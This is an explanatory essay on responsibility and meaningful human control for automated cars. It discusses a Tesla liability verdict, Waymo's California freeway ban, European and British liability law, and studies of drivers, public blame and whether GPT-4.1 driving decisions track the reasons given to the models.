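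The percentages are a weaker guide to moral blame than they seem. A jury has to make the shares add up to 100 so that the damages can be divided, but moral blame has no fixed total. If a court later found that Tesla had behaved better than the jury thought, McGee would owe a larger share without having been any more careless. The punitive award is a better sign of moral condemnation, because the jury imposed it on Tesla alone for Tesla's own conduct.

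In July 2026, while the verdict was still under appeal, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the federal appeals court to overturn it, or at least to reduce the punitive damages to three times the compensation, 快科技 reports. With that reduction, Tesla would owe about $172 million, including $43 million in compensation and about $129 million in punitive damages. The attorneys general argued that Florida law sets this limit and that excessive punitive damages discourage innovations that benefit society.

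Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin gave much the same reason for limiting manufacturers' liability. The reason is weaker here, because they were discussing self-driving cars that save lives, whereas McGee's car was only partly automated and he was not supervising it attentively. The threat of damages could even encourage better innovation, such as a camera that detects when the driver has bent down. Florida senator Tom Leek also proposed a bill to limit carmakers' liability for driver assistance. It stalled in committee in March 2026, but he can introduce it again.

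### Waymo on the freeway

In all three crashes, a person was behind the wheel. California's decision to bar Waymo from freeways in November 2026 shows how responsibility works when the cars have no driver and nobody was hurt.

The trouble had started months earlier, when Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the company paused freeway rides in May and filed a federal recall report in June covering more than a dozen such incidents. Waymo resumed freeway rides later in the year.

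On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another Waymo encountered highway patrol vehicles running a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. In a traffic break, patrol cars with their lights on weave slowly across all the lanes to hold everyone back, usually so that people can work safely on the road ahead. The Waymo tried to get past and moved briefly onto the shoulder. An officer had to swerve in front of it to slow it down.

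*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) quotes recall documents that list eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. California banned Waymo's autonomous vehicles from state freeways two days later. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) quotes the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which called the driverless freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering places where construction crews were working.

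The cars failed to track the reasons of several people. A road agency puts up a closure sign to keep traffic away from its workers. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio count signs and traffic lights as part of the driving system because they reflect the intentions of the people who put them there. Driving past a closure sign is a very clear tracking failure under the theory, because the reason was foreseeable and the agency had already expressed it in a standard form.

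The traffic break is a harder case because the officers were setting a temporary speed limit that was on no map or sign. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, recalls being confused by his first traffic break but slowing down anyway, since an officer weaving about with the police car's lights on probably doesn't want drivers to speed. He argues that driving is a social activity as well as a matter of following rules. This supports the worry about reasons that no engineer anticipated, but it doesn't excuse Waymo much, because traffic breaks are normal on Californian freeways.

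A separate recall involved a subtler failure. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a collision in which a Waymo followed an officer's hand signals at an intersection, and then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. The car seems to have tracked what the officer wanted at one moment but not the next. Waymo finished updating its software to address this on November 6, the day of the traffic break.

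### Who can answer for the driverless car

No individual driver, owner or passenger could reasonably be held responsible for these incidents, and California didn't try to blame one. *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reports that the state restricted the company's permits for deployment and driverless testing. Waymo is also responsible under Nyholm's test, since it owns the cars, monitors them and rewrites their software.

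Waymo also appears to satisfy much of the tracing condition. By June, people there knew that the cars could enter closed lanes, because they had told the federal government so. They must also have known that others would hold the company responsible. According to Santoni de Sio, tracing failed in the 2016 Tesla crash because nobody both knew what the car might do and understood that they would be held responsible for it. If people at Waymo did have both kinds of knowledge, the case shows that the tracing condition can be met even when tracking is poor.

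It also makes the company easier to blame. In the mirror crash, nobody expected the first death, and only a second would have been clearly culpable. Waymo had a warning in the spring and responded by pausing, filing a recall and presumably changing the software before it resumed, so the fair criticism is that it returned too soon or tested the fix too little. The three incidents on November 9 are harder to defend, because they came after two embarrassing days and before the company stopped. In a statement that Potter quotes, Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". Eleven in about six weeks is a lot to describe that way, though how bad it is depends on how many closures the cars handled correctly, which the recall figures don't include.

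A company can be willing to take responsibility for a problem without knowing whether it has solved it. This may have happened with Waymo and school buses. Federal investigators are examining whether a software update failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing buses with flashing red lights. According to Claims Journal, most of the violations came after Waymo said the fix was in place. Two federal agencies are also investigating a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica.

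California addresses that directly by requiring Waymo to show that its fixes work before its cars return to freeways. This amounts to demanding evidence of tracking, and it fits Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's requirement that people be able to demonstrate and verify a system's responsiveness. For now, the company is keeping all 4,488 recalled cars off freeways, and Rivers reported at the end of November that it was still working on a permanent remedy. Removing the cars from roads they can't handle is a legitimate way to restore control, as separate lanes would be, but it gives up the freeway service Waymo was trying to offer.

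### How Germany, Europe and Britain assign responsibility

California held the company to account through its permits. Other governments have tried to settle in advance who answers for an automated car.

In its twenty rules of 2017, Germany's ethics commission said that responsibility moves from the driver to the makers and operators of the technology, and to the public bodies that decide on roads and laws. It also wanted cars to show and record whether the person or the system is in charge. Such a record would help in disputes like the one over McGee's accelerator, although it doesn't show whether the person in charge could have coped.

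A German law of 2021 allows driverless vehicles in approved areas and assigns duties to three parties. The vehicle's keeper, usually a company for a taxi fleet, must maintain it and is liable to victims even when not at fault. The manufacturer must show that the vehicle meets the technical requirements. There must also be a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch the vehicle off remotely and approve manoeuvres it proposes, but who doesn't have to watch it constantly.

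Bonnefon chaired the expert group that advised the European Commission in 2020, and Santoni de Sio was a member. The group's report recommends spelling out the duties of everyone involved, encouraging a culture of taking those duties seriously, making sure that somebody can explain what a car did, and designing fair systems of blame and compensation. These recommendations are not binding, and they do not pick one responsible party. They correspond closely to the four responsibility gaps that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci described a year later.

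Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns responsibility the most clearly of the four. Every authorised self-driving car must have a company, the "authorised self-driving entity", that is responsible for how it drives. A person in the driver's seat while the system is on is a "user-in-charge". Prosecutors can't charge her with careless driving for what the car does, but she must take over when the car issues a proper request, and she remains responsible for things like insurance. If there is no user-in-charge on board, a licensed operator takes over the duties. The company must also nominate an individual to be responsible for the safety information it gives the government. That individual can be prosecuted if the information is false or incomplete. In 2025 the government said it planned to bring the whole scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

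| Rules | Who answers for the driving | What tracing would still require |
| --- | --- | --- |
| German ethics commission, 2017 | Makers, operators and public bodies | A particular person within them |
| German law, 2021 | The keeper pays, and the manufacturer and technical supervisor have duties | A supervisor with enough time and knowledge |
| European expert report, 2020 | Everyone, according to their role | A law that puts the advice into practice |
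| British Act, 2024 | The authorised company or licensed operator | A nominated individual with authority over the cars |

The British rule would not have changed the legal position of a driver like Brown, because a car running Autopilot would not have qualified as self-driving. Under all of these legal systems, a person who supervises a Level 2 car is still the driver. The law is clearest about cars with nobody at the wheel, but most owners of automated cars have cars that still need a driver.

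### Is it enough to name someone?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven faced this question in the debate about weapons. The legal scholar Mark Roorda had argued that an autonomous weapon stays under human control if commanders follow NATO's procedures for choosing targets. He reasoned that these procedures restrict the weapon to situations where it behaves as intended, and that a commander who doesn't follow them is clearly to blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree in part. They accept that a person's place in a system of legal duties helps make it fair to hold her responsible, so a law that gives someone such a place contributes to control.

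But they say the duty is not enough. Drawing on Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, they list what a general would have to consider before using such a weapon, including its accuracy, whether it can obey the law in that particular place, whether an enemy could tamper with it, and whether her staff could switch it off immediately. An official procedure can require her to assess all this even if she is unable to. They also cite evidence that people who depend on computers for decisions may feel less responsible for the results. So they want training, licensing and psychological research as well as liability rules.

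The German technical supervisor is a good test of human control. If she looks after 20 taxis, and each asks for help once every two hours and takes two minutes of her time, she has 20 minutes of work an hour and plenty of time to think. If a storm closes roads across the city and the taxis ask ten times as often, she has 200 minutes of work an hour. She is still the named supervisor with the same duties, but she can no longer understand what most of the cars are doing. The company could hire more supervisors or program the taxis to park in a storm, but it would need to choose before the storm arrives.

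Britain's nominated individual comes closer to what tracing requires, because the threat of prosecution gives her a strong motive to find out what the cars can do. But her legal duty concerns only information, so she could report a weakness accurately and her managers could still put the cars on the road, as happened with the junior tester whose report nobody read. If the government then failed to act on her report, no one would have used the information to prevent a crash, even though the car had a named company behind it and both she and the regulator knew about the weakness.

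The more modest advantage of naming a company is that victims know whom to sue and regulators know whose permit to restrict, even if nobody can say which engineer made the mistake. In Britain an insurer would normally pay the victim and then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, so compensation doesn't have to wait until blame is settled. The tracing condition must still be met inside the company, where outsiders can't easily check it.

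### What a file of crashes leaves out

Investigators open a case when something goes wrong, so their reports contain few examples of control that worked. If a partly automated car makes 1,000 dangerous mistakes and its drivers correct 999 of them, only the remaining one appears in a crash file. Someone who read only crash files would conclude that human supervision always fails, when in this example it fails once in a thousand times. Trips without a crash can make supervision look better than it is, because drivers may have been inattentive on thousands of them when the car happened to need no help.

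The same problem affects tracking, which concerns how a car would behave across many situations. Eleven closed-lane incidents prove that Waymo's cars didn't respond reliably enough to closures, but they don't give a failure rate. If the cars met 1,100 closures in that period, they failed at 1% of them, and if they met 110,000, they failed at 0.01%. A regulator could reasonably act on either figure when workers' lives are at stake, but an engineer would want to know which one was right.

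The NTSB investigates the causes of accidents to prevent the next one, and it isn't supposed to assign blame. A jury weighs the evidence and arguments that two opposing sides choose to present. Most lawsuits never reach a jury, and Tesla has settled other cases over Autopilot deaths. The Benavides verdict may therefore reflect an unusually strong case, or an unusually stubborn defence, more than what juries in general think carmakers owe the public.

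Hindsight makes it harder to assign blame fairly. Once we know that Herzberg died, a one-second delay before braking looks reckless. At the time, an engineer may have been weighing it against the risk that a test car would brake for a plastic bag and cause a crash behind it. The delay was still a bad choice, since Uber relied on a single human supervisor to cover for it, but a fair judgment depends on what the engineers could have known. Investigators can recover some of that from emails and test records, but not what Brown believed about his car in the last minutes of his drive, which Santoni de Sio's diagnosis depends on.

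## Studies of drivers, public blame and AI driving models

Researchers have asked Tesla drivers what they believe about their cars and watched people in simulators steer against a car's automated steering. They have also asked the public whom to blame for hypothetical crashes, and tested whether AI models take human reasons into account when making driving decisions.

### What Tesla drivers said about their cars

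In *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025) analysed 99 interviews with users of Tesla's Autopilot and the beta version of its Full Self-Driving system. They excluded another four interviews, which were in German, to avoid translation errors. The participants came mostly from online Tesla groups, and Tesla had admitted them to the beta programme partly because of their safety scores, so they were probably keener and better informed than the average owner.

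The interviews lasted 78 minutes on average. Meaningful human control didn't come up in them, and the researchers applied the theory afterwards. For the tracking condition, they searched the transcripts for passages about four safety features. They then judged whether each feature had worked as Tesla describes it and whether the driver felt safe or trusted it.

| Feature | What drivers liked | What they complained about |
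| --- | --- | --- |
| Lane keeping | It held the lane on long highway trips | It passed too close to parked vehicles |
| Blind spot monitoring | It showed vehicles they couldn't see | Bright sunlight blinded a camera |
| Collision warning | It noticed a car veering into their lane | It warned about cars that were far away |
| Emergency braking | It stopped for a car the driver had missed | It braked for nothing, or ignored debris |

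More than 80% of the passages about lane keeping and blind spot monitoring were positive on both counts. Results for the other two features, which matter most in an emergency, were mixed. These complaints are about beta software that Tesla has since replaced, so they don't show how its cars behave in late 2026.

Suryana and colleagues call it partial tracking when the car behaves as Tesla promised but not as the driver expects. One driver's car braked hard for a vehicle turning about 200 metres ahead, and he thought the braking could get him hit from behind. This makes the driver's comfort part of the test for tracking. That is the wrong test on Veluwenkamp's view that a car should respond to good reasons, because a driver may dislike braking that was justified.

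An earlier conference paper on the same interviews, *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2024), examined instead whether the car had done what the driver wanted. In 13 of the 54 passages where drivers said they felt safe, it hadn't. One driver felt safe even though the car was slow to brake, because he could easily brake himself, and others assumed that the car knew better. But in all 37 passages where drivers felt unsafe, the car had failed to do what they wanted. A driver's unease therefore seems to be better evidence that tracking failed than her confidence is that it succeeded. Neither paper could include failures that drivers never noticed, such as when the car didn't detect a pedestrian who then stepped back in time.

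### Knowing the duty and doing it

For the tracing condition, the researchers looked at drivers, since Tesla makes them responsible. They checked whether drivers knew they had to stay alert with their hands on the wheel, were ready to step in, and accepted responsibility.

Thirty-nine drivers talked about keeping both hands on the wheel and 13 about keeping only one on it. Twenty-six said their alertness depended on the system they were using, and 28 said the same about their readiness to intervene. They typically watched Full Self-Driving closely because they expected it to make mistakes, and relaxed when they used Autopilot, especially on highways. One admitted to looking at the scenery and "enjoying the ride". Some rested just enough weight on the wheel to stop the car's reminders.

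Nineteen drivers explicitly accepted responsibility for the car. The researchers don't report anyone denying it, but they kept only themes that at least five drivers had mentioned, so they could have left out a few denials. People talking to a researcher on video may describe themselves as more careful than they are, so the drivers' admissions of inattention are more convincing than their claims to keep two hands on the wheel.

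Suryana and colleagues conclude that neither system fully satisfies the conditions for meaningful human control. They suggest that cars should give stricter reminders on highways and fewer in cities, where drivers already pay attention. This makes sense because drivers are most likely to stop watching where the system works best.

A different problem appears in an interview with a driver who had no peripheral vision on the right side. The driver praised the blind spot display and doubted being able to get through Atlanta's wide interstates without Autopilot. The researchers list both comments among the successes, and for this driver they are. But the driver was also supposed to take over if the car failed, and wasn't confident of being able to drive those roads unaided. If nobody should have more responsibility than ability, the car's help had put the driver in a position where the law expected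 too much.

### Two ways to share a steering wheel

In their simulator experiment with the motorcyclist, George and colleagues measured how quickly drivers react, which interviews can't show. The 24 participants, aged 23 to 36, came from the student and research community at Delft. Each wore a virtual reality headset and held a steering wheel that could push back. The car travelled at a fixed 50 km/h on a two-lane road, so participants could only steer. In each trial of about 103 seconds, they had to overtake nine slower vehicles while avoiding oncoming traffic.

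After one trial of manual driving, each person completed four trials in each of two steering modes. With shared control, the driver and the automation apply force to the wheel at the same time, so the driver can continuously correct the automation. With traded control, only one of them steers at a time. If the driver pushes the wheel with more than a small force, the automation stops steering, and it gradually takes over again once she has stopped pushing for a second.

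Cars on sale differ in a similar way. *Design intent gets lost in translation* (Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues, 2025) reports that, at the time of the study, Ford's and Nissan's lane centring stayed on while the driver steered within the lane, but Tesla's and General Motors' did not.

In every automated trial, the car failed to detect one motorcyclist and steered toward him without alerting the driver. The participants knew the system could make mistakes and that they would have to intervene. After each trial, they rated seven statements from 1 to 10, such as "I felt that I had sufficient control over the automated vehicle". Five of the seven came from the properties that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues proposed for engineers.

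Participants' reaction times were 1.33 standard deviations shorter with shared control than with traded control (p < 0.001). With traded control, they also came closer in time to hitting the motorcyclist (p = 0.03) and used more force on the wheel. The likely reason is that shared control keeps the driver's hands busy. However, some of the difference in reaction times may come from how the researchers defined a reaction. With shared control, it was the moment when the driver began to push against the automation, and with traded control, it was the moment when she took over.

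The researchers also made 15 predictions about how people's ratings would relate to their driving, and the results supported only one. The more drivers and the automation pushed against each other, the less the drivers felt that the car understood their intentions (slope −0.34, p = 0.001). The car had no understanding of their intentions, because it was following a path that the researchers had recorded beforehand. George and colleagues infer that careful tuning of the steering may be enough to make drivers feel understood. That could make a good system more pleasant to use, but it could also lead drivers to trust a car that is about to hit someone.

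### Feeling in control and being in control

George and colleagues found that slower reactions were associated with a stronger feeling of control (slope 0.24, p = 0.01). They had expected people who reacted quickly to feel more in control.

Whether a driver has control depends on what she can still change. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 7 metres in half a second, so a driver who reacts half a second later has less room to avoid a motorcyclist, however confident she feels. People can also feel in control when they have none. Someone who presses the button at a pedestrian crossing may feel that she made the light change, even if the button isn't connected to anything.

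George and colleagues consider two explanations. People who feel in control may become complacent and react late, or a late reaction may require a bigger movement of the wheel, which feels more like one's own action than a small early correction. They doubt the first explanation because shared control produced both faster reactions and higher ratings for control. But their statistical model already accounts for steering mode, so complacency could still explain the differences within each mode. The experiment can't show which explanation is right.

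The finding is also fragile. If none of the 15 predicted relationships were real and the tests were independent, there would still be a 54% chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% threshold by luck. A strict correction for 15 tests would require a p-value below about 0.003, which the steering conflict result meets but the reaction time result does not.

The researchers also tested relationships they had not predicted. Seven ratings and nine measures of driving make 63 pairs. The researchers had made predictions about 15 of these, and two or three of the other 48 should look statistically significant by chance. They also tested the pairs separately for each mode and did not correct for the number of tests. They present these results only as ideas for later experiments. The same applies to the higher ratings for shared control.

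The experiment has limits besides its small, uniform sample. Nobody could get hurt. The car also failed in every automated trial, so participants soon had reason to expect a failure. Someone whose automated car has worked for months without a failure would probably react more slowly.

Participants felt responsible in both modes. Apparently, telling them they were responsible was enough, even though the system may have made that responsibility harder to fulfil. In a proposition accompanying his dissertation, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (Suryana, 2026), one of the researchers says that operators will keep feeling responsible only if they continuously perceive the situation as potentially hazardous. This seems too strong, since some Tesla drivers accepted responsibility while they relaxed. It is more plausible as a claim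 about alertness, but that would mean each improvement that makes a partly automated car feel safer also makes its driver less attentive.

### Whom the public blames

People who didn't witness a crash may also blame the driver. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge imagined crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car with shared control had a main driver and a second driver who could override the first, and either could be a human or a machine. Participants rated blame and causal responsibility on scales up to 100, and the researchers combined the two ratings.

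In some stories, the main driver would have avoided the pedestrian, but the second driver wrongly swerved into him. Participants put most of the blame on whoever made the mistake, whether human or machine. In other stories, the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the second driver failed to step in, so both were at fault. In these stories, the human received about 17 points more blame than the machine in each of the first two studies, which had 786 and 382 participants.

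The difference arose mainly because people blamed the machine less when a human was involved. Its blame score was 76 when it drove alone and 60 when it made the same mistake while a human was supposed to be monitoring it. This is good evidence for Elish's moral crumple zone, at least in people's first reactions to a story.

The size of the effect is much less certain. The gap was under 4 points when the drivers had to choose between hitting one person and hitting five. In the largest study, with 2,000 participants, it was 2.6 points. That gap is probably not due to chance, but it is unlikely to decide a court case.

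Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, took the results to mean that the public "and perhaps the courts" would tend to absolve carmakers, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars*. He thought regulators might have to correct for this. The later Florida verdict against Tesla only partly fits his prediction. The jury put most of the fault on the driver but also punished Tesla heavily. Jurors hear evidence about what a company knew, which a short story leaves out.

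The participants may not have been making a mistake. A car can't understand criticism, so it is reasonable to blame it less. Blaming the company less is harder to defend, though the researchers combined the ratings for the company and the car. It is more clearly unfair to blame a driver who could not have prevented the crash, and George and colleagues say earlier research has found that people do this.

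Newer work suggests that people also hold passengers responsible. In *Not in Control, but Liable?*, Zhai, Wang and Liu (2024) ran seven experiments with 2,668 participants, comparing the owner of a private driverless car, a passenger in a driverless taxi and a passenger in an ordinary taxi. In every case the vehicle injured a pedestrian in the same way, and none of the three was driving. Participants still held the owner and the driverless taxi passenger more responsible than the ordinary taxi passenger. The result was similar in China and South Korea, and it was also similar whether or not the person was in the car.

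Participants thought that someone who uses a driverless car should foresee what might happen, though they didn't think these people had more control over the driving. That expectation is hard to justify if the driverless taxi is safer than the ordinary one, because its passenger then has less harm to foresee. It makes more sense for an owner who has chosen an unproven car. Another possible explanation is that participants blamed the nearest person because the driverless taxi, unlike the ordinary one, had no driver to blame. As in the surveys about crash dilemmas, participants were judging stories, and their judgments may change as people get used to driverless taxis.

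### Giving reasons to an AI model

The CARE-Drive study by Suryana and colleagues tests vision-language models, which are AI models that take images and text as input and reply in text. These models can recommend a manoeuvre and explain it, but the explanation may have little to do with how the model reached its decision. CARE-Drive therefore changes the reasons given to a model and checks whether its decision changes.

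The test case is again the slow cyclist on a road with a double yellow line, with the opposite lane empty. The researchers gave three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 a picture of the road and facts such as speeds and distances, then asked whether the car should overtake. Most of the experts they had interviewed earlier recommended overtaking, although it was illegal. In some runs, the instructions also included the thirteen kinds of reasons identified in those interviews. The model always had to put avoiding physical harm first and weigh the other reasons, including obeying the law, against one another.

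| Instructions | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 nano |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No reasons | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Reasons | 20 of 30 | 15 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Reasons, thinking step by step | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 8 of 30 |
| Reasons, comparing both options | 30 of 30 | 25 of 30 | 11 of 30 |

The numbers show how often each model chose to overtake. Without the reasons, none of them ever did.

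The researchers then tested GPT-4.1 with the last set of instructions, adding an oncoming car and varying the situation over 3,600 runs. The next table gives estimates from a statistical model fitted to the results. In the starting case, the oncoming car is 1.7 seconds from a collision, nobody is behind, the passenger isn't in a hurry, the self-driving car has followed the cyclist for 12 seconds, and the AI model's explanation has no length limit.

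| What changes | Estimated chance of overtaking |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 12.4% |
| The gap grows to 8.5 seconds | 74.3% |
| Another car is waiting behind | 34.9% |
| The passenger is in a hurry | 5.6% |
| The car has followed for 24 seconds | 11.9% |
| The explanation must be short | 0.2% |

The response to the gap is what one would hope for. Waiting longer made no clear difference, though the length of the wait should matter to both the driver and the cyclist. The passenger's hurry made overtaking less likely, which surprised the researchers. A careful driver might decide that a passenger's impatience is a poor reason to cross a double line in front of an oncoming car, so this result isn't necessarily a failure.

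The last row is the most worrying. The length of an explanation had a larger effect than anything else the researchers varied, even though it is neither a fact about the road nor a reason to stay behind a cyclist. Similarly, an image classifier mistook huskies for wolves because of snow in the pictures.

### What this proves about tracking

The first table shows that adding the reasons changed the models' decisions, since the rest of the instructions stayed the same, but it doesn't show that the models weighed those reasons. The text described obeying the law as one consideration among several, and the models may have treated this as permission to break a rule. The researchers always gave all thirteen reasons together, so we can't tell which of them mattered. They could check this by removing one reason at a time, or by adding an equally long, irrelevant text. They say that CARE-Drive doesn't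 establish a causal link between reasons and decisions or reveal how a model reasons internally.

Other results also count against tracking. With unlimited explanations, GPT-4.1 overtook in 23 of 30 runs when the opposite lane was empty but in 28 of 30 when a car was approaching. The researchers treat the second figure as strong agreement with the experts, but the experts had recommended overtaking on an empty road. The 8.5-second gap may well have been safe, since human drivers often accept less, but that can't explain why the model overtook more often with a car approaching. A car waiting behind reduced overtaking from 23 runs to 12 when the opposite lane was empty, but increased it when there was oncoming traffic.

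In a driving simulator, the model overtook when the road was clear and stayed behind when a car was coming. This sensible-looking behaviour may just have come from a simple rule, since with short explanations, which the researchers used in the simulator, the model hardly ever overtook in front of an oncoming car, even with the largest gap. They used short explanations because the longer ones took 17 to 20 seconds to produce, by which time the traffic would have changed.

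The researchers left out newer models because of cost and access, and those models may not have these weaknesses. The study also does not show how any car on the road makes decisions. The method is still useful because tracking is easier to disprove than to prove. If one irrelevant detail reverses a decision, that reveals a problem, but a model that passes 3,600 tests on one stretch of road might still fail on the next.

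### Where the evidence fits the philosophy

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin doubted that people could keep watching a car that hardly ever needs them, and the Tesla drivers' accounts largely support this. They also suggest that better automation may not make a supervised car safer. Suppose a system makes one dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and its driver catches 99% of them. If engineers reduce the mistakes to one every 10,000 miles but the driver relaxes and catches only 90%, the rate of uncaught mistakes is still one every 100,000 miles.

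The interviews fit less well with Santoni de Sio's explanation of the 2016 Tesla crash, that drivers may formally accept responsibility without understanding what it involves. Many of these drivers seemed to understand it and relaxed anyway. Suryana and colleagues call this a tracing failure. On the original theory, it looks more like a success, because we can fairly blame a driver who knows the risk and looks at the scenery, just as we can blame the drunk driver. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also wanted tracing to ensure that somebody is able and motivated to prevent the harm, which it doesn't do here. Such a driver is also less at fault than the drunk driver if her attention drifted without her deciding to look away. A less enthusiastic group of owners might fit Santoni de Sio's explanation better.

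Matthias, like Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin, starts from the principle that it is unfair to blame people for what they can't control, but participants in the experiments by Zhai and colleagues did not fully apply it. These results don't refute the principle, since many people can be unfair at once, but they give more support to Liu's fear of scapegoats than to Matthias's fear of a responsibility gap. They are also a reason to favour legal protection like Britain's for the person in the driver's seat of a self-driving car, since the public may blame her for a crash she couldn't control.
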